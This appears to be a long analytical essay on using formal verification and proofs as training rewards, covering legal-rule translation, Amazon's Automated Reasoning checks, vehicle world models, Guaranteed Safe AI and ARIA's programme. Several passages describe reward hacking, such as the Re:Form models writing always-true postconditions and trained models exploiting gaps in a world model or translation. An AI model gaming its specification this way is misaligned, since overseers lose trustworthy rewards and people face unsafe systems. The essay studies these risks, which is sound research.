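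Tax forms are also easier to translate than statutes because the tax authority has already interpreted the law, written the result as instructions for ordinary people, and gathered each year's changes in one place. A model that translates the form uses the authority's interpretation instead of having to make its own.

When models work from the law itself, their translations often differ in meaning. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". A language model matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, and a solver then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees produced different results. Of the 304 pairs of translations with enough in common to compare, only about half were logically equivalent.

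In one disagreement, four models' translations of the EU's AI Act prohibited a system that sorts people by race from their faces and is sold to police forces, and four allowed it. The Act has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric data and law enforcement, and the translations differed on whether it exempts all police use or only police use of lawfully acquired data. The models had only the text of each provision, without the guidelines and related articles that a lawyer would consult, but more context would not have settled the question, because legal commentators also disagree about the wording.

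### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that applies the same idea to company policies. A language model turns a policy document into variables and if-then rules. When a chatbot later answers a customer's question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* says that the solver's check is mathematically sound but the translation may contain errors.

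The solver can catch mistakes that are easy to miss. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a park with discounts, taxes and credits that visitors can buy for less than they are worth. A chatbot tells a pensioner that $35.40 isn't enough to get in. Two Claude models that the team asked to judge the answer accepted it, but the solver found a way to get in for that amount. By the team's calculation, buying 15 credits brings the total cost to just under $35.34.

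For the service's launch, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Many readers would take this to mean that the system recognises 99% of correct answers. In An and colleagues' main test, it recognised 14.9% of them. The figure above 99% in their paper is for what they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

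The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs, based on 59 documents, and ran each pair three times. Nobody had reviewed the automatic translations of the documents.

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558 incorrect answers) | Right approvals (of 1,131 correct answers) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Amazon's system, three translations that must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
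| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows why soundness means little on its own. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report recall, the share of correct answers that are approved. They argue that low recall is acceptable for a customer-service chatbot because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person, whereas a wrong approval may cost the company money.

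A training reward has to meet a different standard, which is how many of the approved answers are correct. In this test, 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, or 5.6%. The figure would be much worse for a model that is usually wrong. If only a tenth of a model's answers were correct and the error rates stayed the same, the share of false rewards would be

(0.9 × 10/558) / (0.9 × 10/558 + 0.1 × 169/1,131) ≈ 52%.

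This is before the model has learned to exploit anything, but there is some evidence that Amazon's system can withstand repeated attempts to get an answer accepted. An and colleagues let a language model revise rejected answers up to ten times using the checker's feedback. The test included 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. Amazon's system accepted an answer to one of them, the three judges accepted answers to nine, and a single judge accepted answers to all 14.

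### A benefit rule with "reasonable efforts"

Consider a made-up rule: "A person who is at least 62 and has made reasonable efforts to find work receives $200 a month." A simple Lean version is:

```
structure Claim where
  age : Nat
  reasonableEfforts : Bool

def payment (c : Claim) : Nat :=
  if c.age ≥ 62 ∧ c.reasonableEfforts = true then 200 else 0
```

A checker can confirm that nobody under 62 is paid, that the payment is always $0 or $200, and that an agency's faster program gives the same result for every claim. A model could earn a formal reward for writing that program.

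But the code takes both the age and the efforts as given. The age is mostly a matter of fact, which an official establishes from a birth certificate. The law also leaves a small gap, since someone born on 29 February 1964 could turn 62 on either 28 February or 1 March 2026. Once someone chooses a convention, a program can calculate the age from the date of birth.

"Reasonable efforts" is harder to formalize. Suppose a claimant sent 12 applications last month, all for jobs that required a licence she didn't have. An official can check the number of applications but must judge whether they amount to reasonable efforts, and two competent officials may disagree.

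| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the program apply the two conditions correctly? | A proof |
| When does someone born on 29 February turn 62? | A legal convention, then calculation |
| When was the claimant born, and how many applications did she send? | Evidence |
| Were her efforts reasonable? | Judgment |

A designer could replace the judgment with a number, such as ten applications a month. A program can check that, but it is a different rule. Someone could qualify by sending ten hopeless applications, while a carer who applied for the only three suitable jobs in town would not. A legislature may decide to accept such results in exchange for certainty, but someone translating the law into a formal specification has no authority to change the rule.

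Another option is to have a language model answer the question. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) does this for confidentiality agreements. The system turns a company's policy into formal rules and factual questions about the contract. A language model answers the questions from the text, and a program applies the rules. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, and people can correct a single answer without redoing the rest. But as a reward, it is only as reliable as the language model's answers. A model in training could learn to write contracts that get favourable but wrong answers, and the formal step would not correct them.

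A translation can also lack a variable for something important. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may approve the statement. It will probably list the fake note as something it couldn't translate, so a trainer should withhold the reward whenever that list isn't empty.

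### When a model writes its own specification

A training system could let one model translate the rule, write the program and prove that the program meets the translation. The model could then make its task easier, as the models in *Re:Form* did when they wrote postconditions that were always true. For example, it could leave out the benefit rule's condition about reasonable efforts, which would simplify both the program and the proof.

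Giving the translation to a second model doesn't help if that model is also rewarded when proofs succeed. Simple checks on the translation block only the crudest tricks. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) train a translator for rules about events over time, with rewards based on a verifier's results. Their system checks that each formula is satisfiable, meaning that some sequence of events could meet it, and that it isn't trivial. But "whenever the alarm sounds, the door opens" and "whenever the door opens, the alarm sounds" would both pass, even though the rule's author can have meant only one of them.

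Testing in commercial tools can become circular in a similar way. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced that the service could write test questions for a customer's policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that changes the policy until it passes its tests. A customer who used both without reading the tests would learn only that the service had revised the policy to pass tests it had written itself.

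A trainer can remove the direct incentive to mistranslate by freezing the translation before training starts and never rewarding a translator for making proofs easier. The translation can still contain accidental errors, which the trained model can find and exploit, so someone has to compare the translation with the original.

### Ways to check a translation

One approach is to have several models translate the same text and use a solver to compare the results. In Amazon's test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut right approvals by almost half. If the three translations had erred independently, each at the single-translation rate of 27 in 558, the expected number of wrong approvals would have been about 0.06. Some of the shared errors probably came from the rules, since all three translations relied on the same automatically produced version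 of each document.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a translation is right, because they can make the same mistake, though disagreement is a useful warning. Vernie and Grabmair found two models that made the same mistake about unfair contract terms, which comparing the two could not have revealed. Both defined a term that the parties had not negotiated as one that a company drafts in advance, though that is only one typical case.

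A checker that works differently from the model should share fewer of its errors. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out the possible readings of a sentence, then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. It abstains when it can't tell. But a pass means only that the formula matches one possible reading, which may not be the one the author intended. For the AI Act's exception, formulas expressing either camp's reading might pass.

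The stored "correct" answers against which translations are compared are often unreliable. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined the standard datasets for translating English into formulas about sequences of events and removed 48% of the data as ambiguous or inconsistent. Its system then scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets. On real driving laws, the system was limited mainly by a formal vocabulary that lacked terms for things the laws mention.

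Translating the formal version back into prose lets people compare it with the original without reading code. The translator must not see the original, or it may repeat the intended meaning instead of describing what the code does. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes this precaution with an airline's policy. Back-translation can show that a rule is wrong but not that one is missing, so the paper's method also numbers every requirement in the source and checks that each has a formal counterpart. A language model writes the back-translation and may miss a small difference, such as "more than 12 months" in place of "at least 12 months".

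Test cases catch such differences if someone tests the boundary. They work best when the people who write them had no part in the translation, like the accountants who wrote the tax returns. Even those returns left more than a quarter of the branches untested, so a trainer would want a solver to generate cases for those branches and a person to decide the right answers.

People are less reliable at reviewing whole translations. Merigoux and colleagues showed Catala code for part of Section 121 to 18 law students with no programming experience, after planting an error that reversed a comparison. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them had spotted the error. The students were French, didn't know US tax law and had been given a two-hour introduction, and the team found the result encouraging. But the people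 doing the translating can miss errors too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four rules that a language model translated in January 2024. The team accepted three wrong translations as correct and noticed the errors only while writing the paper. One translation measured the distance to a satellite along the ground, ignoring its altitude.

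Review works better when people look at specific cases and have time to fix what they find. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting an automatic translation of Ryanair's refund policy. On a set of 62 test questions, the corrected version approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. About a third of the questions were new to the reviewers' version. In one error, the automatic translation denied refunds to all passengers who missed a flight, although the policy made an exception for people denied boarding. Catala's default logic is designed to handle general rules with exceptions like this one. The reviewers also found that the policy didn't make clear whether passengers delayed by five hours could claim a refund if they had still taken the flight.

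Vernie and Grabmair combine the two kinds of checking. Their solver finds the cases on which translations disagree, and a language model turns some of them into short stories for a lawyer to judge. A single decision by the lawyer can rule out many wrong translations. Sometimes, as with the police system that sorts faces by race, the lawyer can only say that the law is unclear. A trainer could leave such cases out of the reward until a court or legislature decides them.

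## Proofs about the physical world

The benefit program in the previous section took the claimant's age as given. A proof about a physical system requires many more assumptions, such as how quickly a vehicle can brake, how two molecules interact, or how much current a power line can carry before it overheats. These assumptions make up the world model. If one of them is wrong, a valid proof can support a false conclusion about the real system.

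### A provably safe vehicle that crashes

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its world model assumes that braking slows it by 8 m/s every second. At speed v and constant deceleration b, the stopping distance is

d = v² / 2b,

which here is 400/16 = 25 metres. If there is an obstacle 30 metres ahead, a checker will accept a proof that the vehicle can stop in time.

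But the road is wet, and the true deceleration is 5 m/s². The vehicle needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s. The proof is still valid, because it is about a vehicle that decelerates at 8 m/s².

Training can make such an error more dangerous. Suppose a driving model is rewarded for speed as long as it proves that it can stop before any obstacle. With 30 metres of clear road, the world model allows √(2 × 8 × 30) ≈ 21.9 m/s, and training pushes the driving model towards that limit. The true limit on the wet road is 17.3 m/s. A cautious human driver could be just as wrong about the brakes and still stop in time by leaving a wide gap. Training removes that gap because keeping one adds nothing to the reward.

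Training can also steer a model towards situations where the world model is most wrong. If the world model leaves out ice, a route planner rewarded for quick, provably safe journeys will choose a frozen road whenever it is shorter. The specification requires stopping before any obstacle, which is what people want, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

Designers can protect against this by assuming less. A proof that covers every deceleration from 3 to 9 m/s² also holds on the wet road. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it includes everything that can happen, and usually some things that can't. But the vehicle must then always allow for the weakest braking. With 30 metres of clear road, its top speed falls to √(2 × 3 × 30) ≈ 13.4 m/s, almost 40% less than before.

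### Proving a control rule safe

A real controller makes many decisions while the vehicle keeps moving. A hybrid systems model combines the controller's choices with differential equations for the motion, such as p′ = v and v′ = a, where p is position and a is acceleration. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, write safety claims in this form:

initial condition → [(control; physics)*] safe

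This means that if the initial condition holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller makes a choice and the physics then runs. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

Suppose the controller can choose at least once every T seconds whether to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. It may accelerate only if the vehicle could still stop after a full round of acceleration. In that round the vehicle covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches speed v + AT. Adding the distance it needs to brake from the new speed gives the condition

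distance to obstacle > v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

At 20 m/s, with B = 8, A = 2 and T = 0.1, the vehicle needs 27.5 metres instead of 25. If the controller brakes whenever the condition fails, the vehicle stays in a proved safe region, where it can always stop in time. A neural network can learn to drive quickly or smoothly within that region.

The proof covers any number of rounds, so it applies to a drive of any length. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* contrasts this with tools that calculate every state a system could reach. In practice, the approximations these tools use limit their guarantees to a few seconds, which is little use for a flight of several hours.

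### Testing the world model on the road

The ModelPlex method turns a proved model into simple arithmetic conditions that a computer can check while the system runs. A controller monitor checks whether the model allows the action that the neural network proposes. A model monitor checks whether the model's physics could have produced the change between the previous measurements and the latest ones.

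In the braking example, the vehicle should slow from 20 to 19.2 m/s in the first tenth of a second, but it slows only to 19.5. The model monitor can detect this immediately, but the vehicle already needs 38 metres to stop and has only 28, so it is too late to prevent the crash.

Fulton and Platzer's answer is to start with several candidate models and take only actions that are safe under all of them. When measurements contradict a candidate, the system drops it. Suppose the candidates assume braking decelerations of 3, 5 and 8 m/s². The vehicle starts with the 13.4 m/s limit, and if a hard braking test on an empty stretch of road shows 5 m/s², the limit rises to 17.3 m/s. One version of the algorithm chooses actions in order to rule out candidates. Fulton and Platzer also describe edits that change the equations, the control rule and the proof together, so that each new candidate comes with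 its own proof. But the guarantee holds only if at least one candidate is accurate, so in this example it would not cover a vehicle on ice whose true deceleration is 2 m/s².

### Monitors as reward terms

A controller monitor can also guide training. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, turned its yes-or-no verdict into a number that measures how far an action is from breaking the rule. For a condition such as x ≥ c, the number is x − c, and if several conditions must all hold, it is the smallest of their numbers. Their basic reward was

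R = G if the action passes the monitor,

R = G + S otherwise,

where G rewards progress towards the goal and S is the monitor's negative number. They didn't pay extra for a large safety margin because this could make the model too cautious to get anywhere.

Qian and Mitsch tested this on a simulated car on a road with speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. Training with the basic reward settled after about 1,250 rounds, compared with 3,000 for a hand-written reward. Some of the trained controllers obeyed the limits, but others broke them when the next limit was lower. In another experiment, they encouraged the car to reach 80 km/h by the end of the 80 km/h zone, and it entered the 40 km/h zone too fast. They suggest adding a shield, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

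These controllers could break the rule because nobody had proved that the trained network followed it. The theorem prover had shown only that the rule was safe in the model, which is a weaker use of proof than a formal reward. Mitsch describes a further step in which a verification tool checks the network's response to every possible input. A trainer could give a formal reward to networks that pass. That would prevent them from breaking the rule, but the world model could still be wrong about the brakes.

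### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this kind of approach for AI systems in general. Their 17 authors include Tegmark, Szegedy, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
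- a verifier, which provides a proof or other quantitative evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that supporters mostly promise a failure rate of zero, which no engineered system has achieved. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

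This answers the objection about zero, but the limit still depends on the world model. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the world model is right, and δ the probability that the world departs from the model. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is still about one in a hundred. Better proofs can reduce ε, but reducing δ takes measurements and testing. Training against the world model can increase δ, as it did for the planner that chose the frozen road.

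In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly argues that Guaranteed Safe AI only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He likes formal verification and maintains a popular software-testing tool, but he would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replies that every engineering discipline already handles a complicated world with simplified models and design rules. Moving the problem into explicit assumptions can also be useful, because people can test an assumption about braking, and one set of tests can support proofs about many controllers.

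A critic of Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, says that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This objection is fair if "guarantee" means certainty about the world. If the guarantee holds only within a model, it makes sense to monitor whether the model still fits the world.

### Mars landings, bridges and adversaries

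Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proofs did not cover the atmosphere, the terrain or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical behaviour will at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

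Omohundro points out that the world has about five million bridges, some of them centuries old, and that they rarely fail. He suggests writing the engineers' design rules in Lean and requiring a proof that each new design follows them. A proof can also cover all future time without simulating it. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the equation of motion is mx″ = −kx, and the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

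never changes. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point.

Another participant in that discussion objected that bridge rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could find a design that met every rule. This objection matters even more for training. The long record of safe bridges comes from engineers who weren't searching for gaps in the rules. Rewarding a model for cheap designs that provably follow the rules will push it toward savings that the people who wrote the rules never considered, even if nobody intends a collapse.

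Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice won't withstand powerful adversaries, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to have a weakness, and that powerful AI systems will find it. He is probably right about software, where an attacker can try millions of inputs. For physical systems, a proof helps only against the attacks that its model includes.

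It is also unclear how detailed a proof's model of the physical world should be. Omohundro discussed the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A critic asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. A proof from basic physics would be impossibly complicated, and a proof from a circuit diagram would be trivial, because power supplies in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro accepted that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but thought they could limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do.

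### DNA, people and neural networks

In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson took this to mean predicting whether any given sequence could harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell contained two billion atoms and covered only 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. Such a prediction would also require measuring the body's starting state. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

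Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a test. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those on the list. This changes what needs proving. The specification is now

requested sequence ∈ approved list,

and a proof that the machine's software enforces it needs no biology. The board takes on the hard question of what counts as harm, which is as open-ended as "reasonable efforts" in the benefit rule. The proof can't say whether a new sequence is safe, and someone could still order approved fragments and join them into something dangerous.

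People are harder to model than brakes, and it is unclear what an approved list for conversation would contain. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann's defence suggests Guaranteed Safe AI for systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that included every possible reaction to a message could rule out almost any message.

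Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Omohundro agrees that proofs about the inner workings of such networks are unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world. The network would submit each proposed action with a proof that the action is safe, and the gatekeeper would block it if the proof failed. Tegmark would go further and replace some networks with verified programs. A gatekeeper's verdict could also serve as a formal reward, but both would accept any action that is safe in the world model, even if it is unsafe in reality.

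Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one in the proof. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a chatbot's users can't see which system is answering them. He expects such proofs to require continuous physical inspection. Omohundro suggests tamper-resistant hardware and trustworthy records of each component's manufacture and maintenance. These would reduce the inspection needed, but a claim that hardware resists tampering depends on another physical model.

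Supporters hope that AI will solve many of these problems. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would transform modelling until it was far more capable than human experts. The Lean results of 2026 support his view on proofs. They provide little evidence about modelling, because proving a theorem doesn't require measuring anything.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

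The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme to which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million. The original plan, led by Dalrymple, was to build a gatekeeper and give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. One group of teams would develop languages for world models and proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems such as power grids.

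By 2026 ARIA had dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled the main AI-training work shortly before applications closed because he thought it would probably have selected no team. He expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that ARIA also cancelled its second call for projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish.

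Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the changes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. AI had progressed faster than expected, and a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann still wants a common language for modelling software, physical motion and uncertainty together. The tools would also help people examine specifications and assumptions, which matter more as AI takes over the proofs. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that some theory projects have closed and others continue, including one on certificates for systems that behave randomly.

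One project on physical operations concerns the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now send their control signals over the internet. The firewall would be useful, but the proof would mainly be about software and would not show whether anyone can model a power grid well enough to prove that an AI system controls it safely.

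ARIA gave other reasons for its change of direction, so the change is weak evidence against world models. But it also means the programme will produce less evidence in their favour.

Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use ARIA's tools to train models. ARIA quotes him as saying that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" because a proof has to cover all cases. Designers can list nearly all the cases that matter for the firewall's software, but a proof about a vehicle covers only the cases in the world model, which may omit conditions such as ice.

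### Physics and chemistry in Lean

Researchers have begun to formalize science. *Formalizing Chemical Physics Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2024) covers two theories of how gases stick to surfaces, along with simple gas laws and equations of motion. By 2025, PhysLean, an open-source library, included parts of electromagnetism, relativity and quantum mechanics. These results were scattered and covered far less of science than Mathlib covers of undergraduate mathematics.

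The Langmuir theory of gases on surfaces shows what a checker can reward. Suppose a surface has many identical sites, each of which holds one molecule, and let θ be the fraction that are full. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure P and the share of empty sites, and leave at a rate proportional to θ. When the two rates balance,

k₁P(1 − θ) = k₂θ, so θ = KP / (1 + KP), where K = k₁/k₂.

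Lean can check this derivation and make hidden assumptions explicit, such as that k₂ isn't zero. Using Lean, the chemists had to add mathematical conditions that the original theories hadn't mentioned. A model could receive a formal reward for such a derivation, or for finding a mistake in a published one.

But some molecules, such as hydrogen on many metals, split in two when they land. Each half needs its own site, so the balance becomes

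k₁P(1 − θ)² = k₂θ², so θ = √(KP) / (1 + √(KP)).

Lean accepts this derivation too. At low pressure, doubling the pressure doubles the coverage in the first theory but increases it by only about 41% in the second. Someone has to measure a real surface to find out which is right.

A trainer might get around this by putting the measurements into Lean and rewarding hypotheses that provably fit them. A model could then add enough adjustable constants to its hypothesis to fit any data, including the errors. Testing the hypothesis on new measurements would expose this, but then the reward would come from an experiment, and the proof would confirm only what the hypothesis predicts.

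Scientists would still need experiments even if the fundamental laws were formalized. Even if known physics already describes everything in ordinary life, as Omohundro argues, calculating how a bridge or a cell behaves from those laws is far beyond any computer, so scientists use approximations tested in particular conditions. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from an approximation, but it can't show that the approximation works in a new situation unless the proof assumes something about the approximation's errors.

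Ammann similarly concedes that in fields such as epidemiology and climate science, verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A formal reward could train a model to find places where two parts of an epidemic forecast assume different infection rates, but someone would still have to count infections to find out which rate is right.

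## How much paid work formal rewards could cover

Nobody seems to have measured how much paid work could have a formal specification. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a related theoretical quantity, the share of tasks whose reward can be measured and codified cheaply enough for an AI agent to undercut a person's wage. That share would rise if AI made specifications cheaper to write.

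Two studies of American jobs give rough upper limits on how much paid work formal rewards could cover. Both use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation.

### Digital work and rule-following work

*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) used three language models to classify 23,850 pieces of work by how much judgment and physical action they require. It found that 48.9% of US work, weighted by hours worked, is purely digital. That share is a loose upper limit on the work formal rewards could cover, since a proof about most physical work would also need a world model.

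The digital share divides into 16.8% that follows a set procedure or is self-evident, 27.9% that requires judgment about the context, and about 4% that requires a specialist or produces new knowledge. The share of work with a formal specification could in principle be higher or lower than 16.8%, so that figure isn't a tighter limit on what formal rewards could cover. The test for procedural work is whether someone could write a complete manual for it. A manual explains how to produce a result, whereas a specification defines which results are acceptable. Proving a new theorem, for example, has a complete specification but no manual. Filing a motion for more time in a court case is procedural, but a proof can't show that the reason given in the motion is true.

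The line between procedure and judgment is also unclear. The three models initially disagreed about it for 18% of all tasks. People have similar trouble with a related distinction, between tasks that mainly produce work and tasks that mainly judge it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored O*NET tasks on this distinction and had four people score 200 of them independently. The four people disagreed so much that Gan concluded that tasks have no single correct score.

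### The RL Feasibility Index

The RL Feasibility Index, first published in May 2026 and since revised, estimates how easily a trainer could build a reinforcement learning environment for each of 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. According to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), the same number of O*NET's 18,797 tasks have a valid importance rating.

A language model first decides whether a task requires substantial physical work. If it does, the task scores 0. Otherwise the model writes a short justification and a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions:

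| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Rare experts, who disagree | A fully deterministic check by a program | 5.2 |
| Ease of simulation | Live markets or people with real stakes | Natively digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Crucial information is tacit | All information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Task variability | Every case is unique | Every case has the same structure | 4.4 |
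| Decision depth | Dozens of dependent decisions | A single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Rare, delayed and holistic | Immediate, for every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complex proprietary interfaces | Text, code or a machine interface | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | Quality lies in a relationship or process | A self-contained product | 6.6 |

All eight count equally. If m is their average, the index is 100 × (m − 1)/9.

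Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the main scores, and GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 repeated the scoring. For whole occupations, the correlation between any two models' scores was about 0.97. The index's developers wrote the rubric with reinforcement learning experts and validated the scores against confirmed cases of deployment. These checks support using the index to compare occupations, though all three models can make the same mistake about a job, and GLM-5.3 scored digital tasks noticeably higher than the other two did.

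In the main results, 43.9% of tasks scored 0 because they were physical. The rest averaged 52. Across all tasks the average was 29.2, and a quarter scored above 56.9. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score near the top, and monitoring jobs such as air traffic controller and power plant operator also score well. Forty-seven occupations score 0, and firefighters score below 5. Chief executives and musicians score low even though AI could help with much of their work. When the developers counted only digital tasks, physicists, biochemists, editors and authors fell below the median, which suggests that alignment research may score low too.

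The first dimension is the most relevant here. A quarter of digital tasks scored 3 or less for verification, and a quarter scored 7 or more. The average was 5.2 and the standard deviation 2.1, so by Cantelli's inequality (which limits how many values can lie far above an average), at most about 17% of digital tasks can have scored 10, or less than a tenth of all tasks. The true figure is probably much lower, and it would include tasks that a program can check by running tests or matching answers.

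### Why "trainable" is a broader category

Karpathy, an AI researcher, says a model can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts and have an automated process reward each one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei similarly expects AI to become much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify. A proof checker can supply the reward, but so can a simulator, a set of tests or another AI model.

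A power plant simulator, for example, can score how steadily an operator keeps the output on target. A model could learn a lot from those scores even though nobody has formally specified what good operation is or proved that the simulator matches the plant.

The index is deliberately generous about rewards. Its annotators are instructed to consider methods that may be available within five years, including better AI judges. It also weights all dimensions equally, so a task can score 1 for verification and 8 for everything else and still get an index of 68. Mental health counselors score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, even though the rubric gives psychotherapy outcomes as an example of contested judgment.

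A formal specification doesn't guarantee that a task is trainable either, because a model that never finds a proof has nothing to learn from.

### Six O*NET tasks in a nested classification

It helps to sort work into four categories, each contained in the one before:

1. **Digital work**, which a person can do entirely on a computer.
2. **Work with a checkable outcome**, where competent people given the same evidence would nearly always agree whether a result is right.
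3. **Work with a formal specification**, where someone can state the main purpose of the task in a formal language.
4. **Work with a complete specification**, where that statement captures exactly what people want.

The third category requires the specification to cover the main purpose. Otherwise, almost all programming would qualify, because properties such as memory safety can be formally specified.

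The table places each of six O*NET tasks, with its wording shortened, in the narrowest category that fits. The tasks were chosen to show how the categories differ, so the table is not an estimate.

| Occupation and task | Narrowest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparer: compute tax owed by following the form's instructions | Complete specification, once the facts are fixed | The form determines every figure, but a proof can't show that the client declared all their income |
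| Computer hardware engineer: design processors and custom chips | Formal specification | An instruction set defines the right results but says nothing about cost or power |
| Bookkeeping clerk: check postings for accuracy and proper codes | Checkable outcome | A program can prove that the books balance, but someone has to compare the entries with the receipts |
| Lawyer: draft contracts, wills and leases | Digital | Good lawyers disagree about which risks a client should accept |
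| Secondary school teacher: prepare, give and grade tests | Digital, if the tests are online | An answer key settles some marks but not whether the test asks the right questions |
| Registered nurse: monitor patients and record changes in their condition | None | Someone has to observe the patient |

The bookkeeping task shows that work can meet a formal requirement and still be wrong. If a clerk records a $900 rent payment as travel, the books still balance. An accountant with the receipt would spot the error at once, so the outcome is checkable, but the proof would cover only the arithmetic.

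A task's category also depends on how finely one divides the task. Checking a nurse's medication list against a table of known drug interactions is digital and easy to specify, although most nursing isn't. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, for example, split a chiropractor's task of diagnosing health problems into gathering the patient's history, examining the patient and making the diagnosis. A formal reward might cover one small part of a job without covering any whole task on O*NET's list.

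Much of the rule-following digital work probably resembles the bookkeeping task, because office workers spend a lot of time matching records to events in the world. If so, complete specifications cover well under 16.8% of working time. This is a judgment, but programmers could test it by trying to write specifications for a random sample of O*NET tasks.

### How experts grade work that has no specification

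*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) shows what grading involves for the rest. It is OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces something like a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file.

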